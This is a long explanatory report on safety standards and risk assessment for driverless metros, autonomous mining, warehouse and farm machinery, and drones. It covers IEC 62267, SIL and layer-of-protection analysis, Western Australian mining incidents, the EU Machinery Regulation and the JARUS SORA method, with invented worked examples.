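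The argument against this approach is that two lines can both follow the standard and differ a lot in safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that on each line a train passes the platform every two minutes at a steady 15 metres per second. It needs the 143 metres worked out earlier to stop, and at that speed it covers them in 9.5 seconds. If the first line has open platforms and perfect detection, a person who falls at a random moment has about an 8% chance (9.5 seconds out of 120) of falling when a train is already too close to stop. With ten falls a year, the line can expect about 0.8 collisions a year.

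The second line has no detection, but its platform doors prevent 95% of these falls, leaving one every two years. If each person who falls stays on the track for a minute, a train has a 50% chance of passing in that time, so the expected rate is 0.25 collisions a year.

| Line | People on the track per year | Chance of a collision each time | Collisions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open platforms with detection | 10 | 8% | 0.8 |
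| Platform doors, no detection | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Platform doors and detection | 0.5 | 8% | 0.04 |

Collisions are about 20 times as frequent on the first line as on a line with both safeguards. The actual figures would differ, because real trains slow down for stations and people fall more often when a crowd is waiting. But all three designs could comply with the standard if the authority and the regulator accept the risk. A passenger can therefore infer from a line's compliance with IEC 62267 that somebody considered the hazard, but can't infer much about the chance of being hit.

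CORDIS notes that operators and authorities may lack the detailed expertise to specify or approve a modern unattended system. They then have to rely on the supplier, which knows its equipment best but also wants to sell it. The MODSafe partners offered their shared analysis as a partial remedy. The project's coordinator reported that lines in cities including Brussels, Helsinki and Copenhagen were using it or planned to, which is some evidence of demand but doesn't show that the lines became safer.

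National rules can reduce the differences. Before a fully automatic line can open, China's Ministry of Transport requires at least three months of trial running, including 20 consecutive days to the planned timetable in fully automatic mode. The line must average at least 100,000 train-kilometres per service failure, twice the figure for other lines. Signalling may fail at most 0.8 times per 10,000 train-kilometres, compared with once on other lines. These limits cover reliability, so a line can meet them and still have a dangerous platform edge. They still matter for safety because a breakdown on an unattended train leaves passengers waiting with no staff on board.

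IEC's decision looks right for platforms, where the best safeguard depends on the building. It is harder to defend for fire, because smoke harms people the same way in every city. A common minimum for smoke detection and for answering emergency calls would not have interfered much with local law.

### The control centre

An annex to the standard describes the role of the operations control centre, from which staff supervise and manage the line. The annex is informative, so it contains no requirements. The requirements are in clause 8, under monitoring by control-centre staff, the actions of operational staff, and communication systems.

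IEC's definition of unattended operation makes the technical system responsible for every function, but its list of functions allows for control-centre staff in emergencies. The list describes unattended lines more accurately, because nearly every safeguard in the fire row relies on someone in the control centre to receive a message, understand it and act.

A few controllers take over the drivers' emergency work. Suppose a line has 40 trains, each train produces one emergency call every ten hours on average, and a call takes six minutes. The centre gets four calls an hour, which keep one controller busy for 24 minutes. If the calls arrive at random, 40% of them come while the controller is on another call. With a second controller, about 1 in 15 calls have to wait, according to a standard queueing formula.

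Calls in a serious emergency tend to come in bursts. A power failure can stop ten trains at once, and smoke in one train can lead a dozen passengers to press the call button within a minute. Staffing that seems generous on an average day may then be far too low. If each train had a driver, all ten drivers could at least start talking to their passengers. Automatic announcements can cover the first few minutes if someone has recorded a suitable message and the system plays it on the right trains.

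The communication link is another weak point. The emergency call, video and public address are meant to replace a person on board, but they may all use the same radio network. A single fault would then disable all three, which would be a common-cause failure. A project can provide a separate link for voice calls, or make sure that a train can reach a station and open its doors without instructions from the control centre.

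The standard has headings for rescuing passengers and removing stranded trains, both of which need people on the spot. Control-centre staff cannot, for example, carry a passenger in a wheelchair along a tunnel. An unattended line therefore still needs mobile staff, and the farther they have to travel, the longer passengers wait. A city can shorten the wait by placing staff at stations along the line, but each extra employee reduces the savings from removing the drivers.

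### Upgrades and verification

Unlike the 2005 specification, the 2009 standard has a clause on converting existing lines. The IEC still excludes the old system's risks, but considers the method relevant to any equipment the city adds and possibly to the transition. The regulator decides whether to apply the standard.

It can be hard to tell which risks belong to the old system. Suppose drivers have always used a monitor to check the gap at a curved platform before departure. The gap existed before the conversion, so in that sense it is outside the standard. But the conversion removes the driver's check, which was a safeguard, and this creates a new risk. A city that classified the whole hazard as "existing" would miss it. It is safer to list everything the drivers did on that line and treat the loss of each task as a new hazard until something replaces it.

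The IEC standard is stricter about changes to a line that is already driverless than about converting a line to driverless operation. If the regulator considers a change to a driverless line significant, the project should take account of risks from the way new and unchanged parts interact, such as new trains at old platforms. A conversion seems to need at least as much care, because more changes at once.

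The last clause of the standard covers safety verification, including the documents required and who is responsible for them. For a platform with a detection system, the builder might have to show that the sensors detect a small child lying between the rails, that the alarm reaches the signalling system, and that the approaching train brakes within the distance assumed in the analysis. Testing only the sensors would not verify the alarm transmission or the braking.

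Countries organise the approval in different ways. According to the glossary by Benard and colleagues, the French process involves a safety definition case, a preliminary safety case, permission to run tests and a final safety case, with an accredited independent assessor. The glossary defines a safety case as a document showing that a product meets its specified safety requirements. But if the team never listed a hazard, no requirement covers it, and the product can pass every test while the hazard remains. An assessor who only compares test results with the requirements will also miss it, so part of the assessor's job should be to challenge the list of hazards.

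### Still the first edition

IEC's catalogue still lists the 2009 text as edition 1.0, with a stability date of 2028. The responsible committee intends to leave the document unchanged until then, and can afterwards reconfirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. A second edition before 2028 is therefore unlikely, though preparatory work could begin sooner. The companion analysis has the same stability date.

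In 2025 IEC published new functional requirements for the systems that control urban trains. It also revised the next part of that series to reflect functions that the committee had added or deleted. The metro standard's hazard list still follows the 12 functions of 2009, so a project that uses a newer function has to check whether any row covers it. The standard also cites the 2002 edition of IEC 62278, and under IEC's rules only the cited edition of a dated reference applies.

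### Driverless trains on the main line

Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains on its own railway in Western Australia since 2018, but passenger trains on ordinary main lines are much harder to run without a driver. They share the track with freight trains and other companies' trains, the fences have gaps, and roads cross the line. They are also faster. Assuming, as before, a two-second delay and a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train travelling at 160 km/h needs about 1,500 metres to stop, more than ten times as far as the metro train. A camera on the train would have to recognise a person or a fallen tree from that distance, including at night and around curves.

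Human drivers at this speed also often see an obstacle too late to stop, and railways accept the remaining risk. This makes it hard to say what a driverless train has to match. Under GAMAB, it would be enough to do at least as well overall as the present railway with drivers. But a comparison based only on collisions would leave out a driver's other work, such as sounding the horn, warning the control centre about a cow near the fence and noticing that the track feels rough.

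Europe's Rail, the EU's partnership for rail research, is analysing the hazards of automatic operation on main lines. A team led by Hitachi Rail STS first issued its *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) in December 2024 and was still revising it a year later. In response to comments, the team made a late addition of an annex that links functions, requirements and hazards. These links let readers check that every hazard led to a requirement, a connection that clauses 7 and 8 provide for metros.

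Europe's Rail handles perception and remote driving in separate work packages. This is sensible for a large project, since different specialists work on cameras and on braking, but it can miss combined failures. If fog blinds the cameras while the radio link to the remote driver is slow, each team may have assumed that the other system would be working. Somebody has to analyse the whole train before anyone can claim that the safeguards replace the driver.

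Some railways are easier to run safely without a driver because they are slow and partly closed. Tiusanen and Öörni's *Safety concepts to enable autonomous train operations in semi-restricted industrial areas* studies driverless trains on industrial sites, which typically have a small rail network for moving raw materials and products at low speed. At 20 km/h, with the same delay and deceleration as in the main-line example, a train stops in about 33 metres, well within the range of existing sensors. The site owner can also control who enters and train the workers. However, a heavy freight train would need more distance to stop because it brakes less sharply. Workers and trucks may also still cross the track, so the site lacks the main protection that the metro standard assumes.

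## Mines, warehouses and farms: keeping people away from unmanned machines

Haul trucks in an open-pit mine carry ore on dirt roads that change as the pit grows, and they share those roads with water carts and pickup trucks that have drivers. Mining companies began running haul trucks without drivers in about 2008. Because the trucks have no guideway like a metro train's, the companies use a controlled area, a mapped zone where unmanned machines may move and people may enter only under set conditions. Builders of driverless warehouse trucks and unmanned tractors use versions of the same idea. A University of Queensland white paper, *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), counts 183 installations of automated mining equipment worldwide in 2022.

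The boundary also has to keep the machines in. Rails keep a train on its route even if its computer has the wrong position, but a truck relies partly on its positioning equipment to stay in the zone, so a position error can send it out of the zone or over an edge.

How much a site depends on the boundary is mostly a matter of stopping distance. The formula used earlier for trains gives these results, with invented but plausible figures:

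| Machine | Speed | Delay | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse truck | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 1 m/s² | 1.9 m |
| Tractor | 3 m/s | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 5.3 m |
| Haul truck | 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) | 2 s | 2 m/s² | 53 m |

A laser scanner can easily cover two metres of flat floor, so people can walk among warehouse trucks. A haul truck would have to recognise a person more than 50 metres away, at night and in dust, so mines rely much more on keeping people out. Tractors stop quickly, but a crop can hide a child, and few farmers can fence every field.

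### One ISO standard for each workplace

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate safety standard for each of these machines. ISO 17757, for mining and earth-moving machines, came out in 2017, with a second edition in 2019. It covers the autonomous system function by function, including positioning, the digital terrain map, perception, navigation, communications and the supervisor's system. The metro standard starts from the driver's work instead. A mine that follows ISO 17757 still has to work out what else its drivers did, such as noticing a soft road edge.

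ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. It has requirements for the truck, methods for verifying them and an annex on preparing the zones where the truck will run. This preparation matters because a truck that is safe in a wide aisle can crush someone in a narrow one. ISO 18497, for farm machinery, has had four parts since 2024: design principles, obstacle protection, operating zones, and verification.

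| | ISO 17757 (mining) | ISO 3691-4 (warehouse trucks) | ISO 18497 (farm machinery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | A zone for autonomous operation, with controlled entry for people and staffed vehicles | Zones that the site prepares, with enclosures where people cannot safely share the space | A defined operating zone that the machine must not leave |
| Detection of people | Perception on the machine, combined with other measures according to the risk assessment | Sensors covering the truck's path, tested with cylinders that stand in for a leg and a body | An obstacle protection system |
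| Stopping | Remote stop for a machine and for the whole fleet | A stop before the truck hits a stationary person, and emergency stop buttons | A safe state when the machine detects a person or can no longer work safely |
| Supervision | A system that assigns work and displays each machine's position and condition | Little continuous supervision; authorised staff for manual and maintenance modes | An operator, nearby or remote, who can monitor and stop the machine |

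### How dependable a safeguard has to be

A detector that works most of the time may be good enough for a rare hazard but not for a daily one. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics, therefore sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates. The bands apply to the average probability that a function fails when needed if the site needs it no more than once a year, and to the rate of dangerous failures per hour if the function is in frequent or constant use.

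| Level | Failures per demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Even low hourly failure rates add up across a fleet that runs for many hours. If each truck has a braking function at the weak end of SIL 2, it has one dangerous failure per million hours on average. A mine that runs 50 such trucks around the clock accumulates 438,000 truck-hours a year, so it can expect a dangerous failure about every 2.3 years.

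The level applies to the whole function, from sensor to brake. If the sensor and the brake each fail one time in 200, the function fails about one time in 100. This calculation covers only random hardware faults. Software errors are in every copy from the start, so IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how engineers specify, write and test the software.

ISO 3691-4 uses a related scale of performance levels, from a to e. Systems that detect people generally have to reach level d, which corresponds roughly to SIL 2.

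### Adding independent layers

Very dependable equipment is expensive, so engineers often combine several cheaper safeguards. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the analyst estimates how often a dangerous event begins, multiplies that rate by each safeguard's probability of failure, and compares the result with a tolerable rate.

In an invented example, someone enters a haul road once a year and meets a truck one time in ten, so without safeguards there would be 0.1 dangerous encounters a year. The tolerable rate is 0.00001 a year, so the safeguards together may fail only one time in 10,000. A single safeguard would have to be at the top of SIL 3. Two independent safeguards that each fail one time in 100 would also meet the target, because 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 is 0.00001.

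Now suppose that both safeguards use the same positioning system. With the first, the control system stops trucks near anyone inside the boundary. With the second, each truck brakes when its map shows someone ahead. A positioning fault disables both safeguards one time in 1,000. The probability that both fail is now about 0.0001 + 0.001, or 0.0011, and the rate rises to 0.00011 a year.

| Safeguards | Dangerous encounters per year | Compared with the target |
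|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10,000 times |
| Two, fully independent | 0.00001 | Equal |
| Two, with a shared positioning fault | 0.00011 | 11 times |
| Three, all with the shared fault | 0.0001 | 10 times |
| Two with the shared fault, plus radar | 0.0000011 | About one-ninth |

The shared fault causes only about a tenth of each safeguard's failures, but it causes most of the cases in which both fail. Adding another safeguard that needs the same positions barely helps. Adding radar that also fails one time in 100 but does not need the positions brings the rate well below the target. When safeguards share a component, engineers should usually add a different kind of safeguard before improving the existing ones.

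The inputs are also uncertain. Analysts in the process industry usually assume that a trained person's response fails at least one time in ten, so they could not treat a rule as being as reliable as either safeguard here. The estimate of one entry a year is a guess about behaviour. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes a light vehicle that entered a controlled area at a mine without following the entry process and collided with a haul truck. The truck had a driver, but autonomous mines depend on the same kind of access rule, and the people who broke this one were supervisors. If people enter ten times as often as the analyst assumed, the accident rate is ten times as high.

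### Western Australia's code of practice

Western Australia approved what Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY* called the world's first safety code for autonomous mining systems. The code, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), is guidance, and a mine may use another method that is at least as safe. But a court may treat the code as evidence of what the industry knew about a hazard, so companies have a strong reason to follow it.

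The code applies two of the principles for accepting risk described earlier. Mines should control hazards as far as is reasonably practicable, as under ALARP. They should also be at least as safe as a conventional mine, a standard similar to GAMAB, even after losing communications.

Its preferred safeguard is to keep people and staffed vehicles away from autonomous machines where possible, and planners should consider separate roads for light vehicles. Where the two have to mix, the mine needs access control, traffic rules and several layers of protection. If part of the system fails, the machines should shut down to a safe condition. Emergency procedures should let staff isolate the area and stop the machines, and a member of the autonomous mining team should brief rescuers before they go in.

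The code also divides the work between the companies that build the system and those that use it. Builders should tell the mine about residual risks, and the mine should include them in its safety plan. Both need a formal process for managing changes, because a new road or a software update can invalidate the original risk assessment. The code does not apply to remote operations centres, which is a large omission for mines that run their trucks from a distant city.

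Other industries and countries have used the code. The Global Mining Standards and Guidelines Group based its international guidelines on it, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *DMP code to guide global safety*. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021) acknowledges the mining code as a source for rules on farm machinery. ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, an entry in a government directory for businesses, still lists the mining code as current guidance in Western Australia.

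### The intersection that drivers could not see

In 2014, while experts were still writing the code, an autonomous truck and a water cart with a driver collided at BHP Billiton's Jimblebar iron ore mine. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator on a night shift directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and follow a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection was in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground.

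The water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know that the truck would turn, and tried to swerve when this became clear. The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not prevent the collision. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

Change management was the procedural safeguard that failed. Staff opened the new loop to trucks before anyone had marked the junction or told drivers about it. WorkSafe WA lists the inadequate process for planning and assigning roads in the control system as a contributory cause.

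The mine's other safeguards included a display in the water cart that let the driver monitor the truck's path, but it worked only if the driver looked at it and understood it. Because the junction was unmarked, the driver had little reason to check. The missing signs therefore probably made the display less effective too, even though the signs and the display shared no equipment.

The truck detected the hazard too late. A vehicle approaching in the opposite lane is normal traffic, so the truck would normally have no need to brake until its own turn put the cart in its path. Based on the figures in the first table, the truck needs 53 metres and about 7.6 seconds to stop. If the cart is also travelling at 40 km/h and does not brake, it covers another 84 metres in that time, so the truck would have to start reacting when the vehicles are about 137 metres apart.

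The published code lists this hazard as a failure to turn a virtual intersection into one on the ground, but leaves the safeguard to the mine. A control system could block the release of a new intersection until someone at the site confirms that the signs are in place. That person could still confirm it wrongly, but nobody could release the intersection after forgetting this step.

### People who have to go inside

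Controlled areas work best when nobody needs to enter them, but people have to go in to recover broken-down trucks. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes two autonomous trucks that stopped, as intended, when a communications trailer failed and network coverage dropped. Two operators went to recover them manually, and as they tried to board, the trucks unexpectedly drove forward.

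The loss of communications had triggered the correct fallback, a stop. But a stopped truck is safe to approach only if it cannot start again, which requires a lock that the person boarding can control. The same failure was also thought to have cut communications to vehicles with drivers, and so to have affected both the trucks and the people sent to deal with them. After an autonomous truck and an excavator collided at Queensland's Goonyella mine, inspectors likewise advised mines to review how they start up after communications outages, Australia's Mining Monthly reported. The chief inspector said the equipment had no defects.

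Excavators have remained an exception to separation. The same report said that no manufacturer had successfully automated loading, so an operator still sat in the cab while trucks pulled up alongside. Semi-autonomous bulldozers can also come close to occupied excavators. The NSW Department of Planning, Industry and Environment's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) investigates an accident at the Wilpinjong coal mine on 27 May 2019, when an operator was in the excavator. Afterwards the mine fitted excavators with a system that sounds an alarm when a dozer comes close and stops the dozer if it comes closer still. According to Australia's Mining Monthly, excavator operators can now stop every semi-autonomous dozer from the cab, and anyone entering on foot must carry a stop device. People inside the area can therefore stop the machines without calling a control room.

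Separation can also protect people when the machines go wrong. In March 2019, two autonomous trucks slid into each other on a wet road at Jimblebar, one at 27 km/h and the other at 14 km/h. Nobody was hurt because no workers were present. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* criticised the state's code for having no guidance on heavy rain beyond suspending operations in bad weather. The code does list sliding and skidding as risks, but a mine still has to decide when conditions are too wet for its trucks to operate.

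Even with these accidents, autonomous trucks may be safer than manual ones. The Queensland white paper says their overall collision risk is markedly lower, citing an analysis of incidents recorded at Jimblebar. However, the records come from the mine itself, and one site may not be typical.

### The European machinery rules

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) makes several of these safeguards legal requirements for machinery sold in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company.

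Autonomous mobile machinery must work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. It must do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. Signs and a radio call at the entrance would probably not satisfy the first option, since neither is a guard or a protective device. A large pit without a fence or sensors at its edge would then need detection devices on every autonomous truck.

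The communications rules address the hazard in the 2021 near miss. Losing or regaining a network connection must not cause a machine to start unexpectedly. If a machine's behaviour can change through learning, its control system must also prevent it from acting outside its defined task and movement space.

The regulation defines a supervisor as a person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. Where a supervisory function is relevant, it must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and warn of present or impending danger. The supervisor need not watch constantly, but the machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. A field robot that loses its link to the supervisor would therefore have to stop. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery industry association CEMA, describes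 the supervisor's job as monitoring the robot in autonomous mode.

The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Taken literally, this would block a remote stop when a camera fails, which can hardly be the intention. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order. It is less clear how the limit on the supervisor's actions applies to a control room operator who assigns routes, as at Jimblebar. A manufacturer could argue that dispatching is a separate function. The supervision clause also does not limit how many machines one person may supervise.

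Farm tractors covered by the EU's separate tractor regulation are exempt, but machinery mounted on them is not. Two autonomous machines doing the same job in a field can therefore face different rules if only one of them is legally a tractor.

A 2024 act amended the regulation by adding provisions for emergencies in the internal market. A larger change, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moves machinery out of the part of the AI Act that would have directly imposed the full set of duties for high-risk AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission must instead write those requirements into the machinery regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744,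 Articles 2 and 3*. A manufacturer that uses AI to detect people may therefore have to meet the general machinery rules in January 2027 and the AI-specific ones up to 18 months later.

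## Drones: a risk score for each flight and safeguards to match

A mine can keep people away from its driverless trucks, but a drone often has to fly over land that its operator doesn't control. The danger to people below varies a lot from flight to flight, because the same drone is far more likely to kill someone over a crowded street than over a forest. Aviation regulators therefore developed a method that scores the risk of each operation and uses the score to set the required safeguards.

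The method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities. Version 2.0 came out in January 2019, and JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out version 2.5. SORA applies to "specific" flights, the middle of three risk categories. Low-risk "open" flights need no individual approval, while "certified" flights, such as those with passengers, require regulators to approve the aircraft itself.

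SORA sets a fixed limit of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The limit for collisions with crewed aircraft is one per 10 million hours where pilots mainly watch for and avoid each other, and one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aviation does.

Meeting the ground target depends on how often operators lose control and how often a loss of control kills someone. Suppose one loss of control in 1,000 over farmland would kill someone. An operator could then lose control about once every 1,000 flight hours and still meet the target. Over a suburb with ten times as many people, about one loss in 100 would kill someone, so the limit would be about once every 10,000 hours. These figures are invented, but the whole method follows this logic.

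### Mapping the flight

In another invented case, an electricity company wants to inspect a power line in farming country near a suburb. Its drone has a wingspan of 3 metres and a top speed of 30 metres per second. It will fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the remote pilot cannot see it. In step 1 the company describes the operation and maps four zones.

| Zone | Purpose | In this case |
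|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Normal flight | 20 m on each side of the line, up to 100 m high |
| Contingency volume | Room to recover a drone that has strayed | Another 30 m to each side and 20 m above |
| Ground risk buffer | Where a drone should come down after leaving the contingency volume | Another 120 m to each side |
| Adjacent area | Where a drone that flies away might crash | Out to 5.4 km, or three minutes at top speed |

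A simple rule makes the buffer here as wide as the drone's greatest height. A drone that leaves the contingency volume is out of control by definition, and the crew should start emergency procedures. A crash also counts as a loss of control, wherever it happens.

### The ground risk class

In step 2, the company looks up the flight's ground risk class. The full table covers drones up to 40 metres, but the columns below show only the smaller sizes.

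| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controlled ground) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The company must use the highest population density in the first three zones, which together reach 170 metres from the line. The nearest suburban houses are 250 metres away, and the land in between has fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, so the initial class is 5.

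In Step 3, the operator can subtract points for safeguards that make a crash less likely to kill someone. Each point represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk.

| Safeguard | Low robustness | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltering: people are under roofs that the drone would not break through | 1 | 2 | – |
| Restrictions on where or when the drone flies | – | 1 | 2 |
| Observation of the ground during the flight | 1 | – | – |
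| A softer impact, for example with a parachute | – | 1 | 2 |

The company claims one point for sheltering, which leaves a final class of 4. Flights with a final class above 7 are too dangerous for SORA.

### Robustness: how good a safeguard is and how well it is proved

A safeguard's robustness is the lower of two grades, integrity and assurance. Integrity is how much the safeguard reduces the risk, and assurance is how certain anyone can be that it does. For low assurance, the operator declares that the safeguard meets the requirement. For medium assurance, the operator provides evidence, usually from tests or flight data. For high assurance, a competent third party, which may be the regulator, verifies the claim.

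Suppose the company fits a parachute good enough for high integrity but only declares that it works. The robustness is then low, and the company gets no points for the parachute. It would get one point if it had test results and two if it had independent verification. Operators therefore have a reason to pay for testing and verification as well as for equipment.

### The air risk class

Steps 4 and 5 estimate how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. Air risk classes run from a, where such meetings are extremely rare, to d. The class depends on altitude, nearby airports, air traffic control, and whether the land below is urban. An operator can lower the class by avoiding certain places or hours. The power line is assumed to be in class b.

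To replace the pilot's lookout, Step 6 requires a BVLOS drone in classes b to d to have a way to detect other aircraft, decide what to do, command the manoeuvre, carry it out and check the result. The required robustness is low in class b, medium in c and high in d. In class b below 500 feet, JARUS expects drones to avoid traffic mostly by descending quickly.

The company could instead post observers along the line. JARUS assumes that an observer cannot see traffic more than two nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) away, and says a warning should reach the remote pilot within 15 seconds. If a helicopter at 60 metres per second approaches the drone head-on, they close that distance in 41 seconds. A 15-second delay leaves 26 seconds, and the drone needs 20 seconds to descend from 100 metres at 5 metres per second. Observers can work here only if they spot the helicopter near the two-mile limit and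 the pilot reacts almost at once.

### One level for the whole operation

Step 7 combines the two classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. Each class requires a minimum level, and the flight gets the higher of the two. At a higher SAIL, the operator needs stronger grounds for confidence that the drone will stay under control.

| Minimum SAIL | Final ground class that requires it | Air class that requires it |
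|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or lower | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | – |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | – |
| VI | 7 | d |

The power-line flight is SAIL III because its ground class requires level III, while its air class requires only level II. In air class c, the flight would be SAIL IV even if the company earned enough points to lower its ground class to 2. A parachute would still make people on the ground safer, but it would not lower the SAIL.

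Suppose the houses are 150 metres from the line instead of 250. They fall inside the buffer, so the company has to use the suburb's density, between 500 and 5,000 people per square kilometre. The ground class after sheltering rises from 4 to 5, and the SAIL rises to IV. The next table shows the effect of density with everything else unchanged. Its last column comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

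| Highest density | Final ground class | SAIL | Proof of safe design in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 3 | II | Designer's declaration may be enough |
| Under 500 | 4 | III | Designer's declaration may be enough |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | IV | Design verification report from EASA |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | V | Type certificate from EASA |

The company could return to SAIL III by fitting a parachute with medium robustness. It would then have to recalculate the buffer, because a drone under a parachute drifts with the wind. A drone descending from 120 metres at 5 metres per second takes 24 seconds to land, and a wind of 8 metres per second would carry it 192 metres in that time. A buffer that wide could include a denser part of the suburb and raise the ground class again.

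### Containment after loss of control

A winged drone cannot stop in mid-air, so step 8 covers containment, the technical and operational measures that keep an out-of-control drone inside the buffer. The required robustness depends on the drone's size, its SAIL, gatherings of people within a kilometre and the average population density of the adjacent area. JARUS uses the average because nobody can predict which way an out-of-control drone will go.

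If the adjacent area averages 3,000 people per square kilometre and has no large gatherings, the company needs only low containment at either SAIL III or SAIL IV. If 50,000 people are at an outdoor event within a kilometre, the company needs medium containment at SAIL III but still only low containment at SAIL IV. A drone at SAIL IV should lose control less often than one at SAIL III, so fewer flights depend on containment.

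### The safety objectives

In step 9, the SAIL determines how robustly the operator must meet each of 17 operational safety objectives. The table groups the objectives by the work they cover.

| Objective | SAIL III | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|
| **In place of the onboard pilot's senses and judgement** | | |
| Defined, measurable limits on weather and other conditions | Medium | Medium |
| Drone designed for adverse conditions | Medium | **High** |
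| Automatic protection from flying errors | Low | **Medium** |
| Safe recovery from human error | Low | **Medium** |
| Displays and controls that suit the crew | Low | **Medium** |
| Suitable radio link | Low | **Medium** |
| Adequate external services, such as a mobile network | Medium | **High** |
| **Remote crew** | | |
| Training | Medium | Medium |
| Coordination between crew members | Medium | Medium |
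| Fitness to operate | Medium | Medium |
| **Procedures and organisation** | | |
| Operating procedures | High | High |
| Competent operator | Medium | **High** |
| Maintenance | Medium | Medium |
| Check that the drone is in the correct configuration | Medium | Medium |
| **Design and manufacture** | | |
| Competent manufacturer | Low | **Medium** |
| Airworthiness design standard | Not required | **Low** |
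| Design for system safety and reliability | Low | **Medium** |

Ten objectives become stricter at SAIL IV, and eight of those need evidence from the drone's designer. The requirements for crew training, fitness and coordination stay the same, and those for procedures were already at the highest grade. Moving the houses closer therefore mostly changes which drone the company can use. The EU is stricter still on the airworthiness standard, requiring medium robustness at SAIL IV.

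These objectives only partly cover the pilot's senses. A pilot on board can feel an unusual vibration or smell an overheating battery, but no objective deals with either directly. The designer has to identify such warnings and fit sensors for them. JARUS built its list around loss of control, so it did not go through the pilot's tasks one by one, the way the IEC did with a metro driver's tasks.

In step 10 the operator assembles the evidence into, in effect, a safety case. Version 2.5 recommends agreeing the classes and the SAIL with the regulator before gathering all the evidence, when a mistake in the population density is much easier to correct.

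### Objections and replies

The classes are coarse, so a suburb with 4,900 people per square kilometre is in the same band as one with 510, although nearly ten times as many people are at risk. Yet an increase from 490 to 510 raises the class. JARUS replies that its assumptions are conservative, and it lets operators calculate their own ground risk with the mathematical model behind the table. This helps companies with the expertise to use the model, but small operators will probably keep to the table.

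The density figures can also be wrong. Census maps usually show commercial, recreational and industrial areas as unpopulated, even though these areas can be crowded at some times of day, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). EASA says regulators can assign them a high density. Operators, who are in the best position to check, can then get extra credit if they show that few people are present during the flight.

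Experts set many of the requirements by judgement. JARUS describes its list of objectives as the collected experience of many experts and says that the SAIL is not quantitative. The safety integrity levels used for machinery each have a failure rate attached, but a requirement such as "medium" crew training does not. The ground classes have had a stronger basis since version 2.5, when JARUS rebuilt them on a published mathematical model. The corresponding document for air risk was still in preparation when that version came out, so the air classes are harder to check.

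Drone companies also helped to write the rules. An employee of the delivery company Wing and a Swiss regulator co-led the task force for the main document. Like metro suppliers, these companies have expertise and a commercial interest. Records of losses of control would be better evidence than the judgement of companies or regulators. EASA plans to collect data on drone use and incidents, which could eventually show whether operations at a higher SAIL lose control less often.

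Dependence between safeguards is a more serious problem. Subtracting points is equivalent to the multiplication in layer of protection analysis, so it also requires independent safeguards. If 1,000 people are outdoors by day and 900 of them go indoors at night, 100 remain exposed. An operator who claimed one point for flying at night and another for sheltering would calculate that only 10 are exposed, because both points count the same people going indoors. The regulator has to catch this double counting.

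As with the mine trucks, a positioning error could disable two safeguards at once, here control and containment. JARUS recommends looking for common-mode failures when several drones fly together, as in a light show. For a single drone, this check presumably falls under the design objective for system safety. That objective needs only low robustness at SAIL III, so a declaration is enough, which seems weak protection against a fault this serious.

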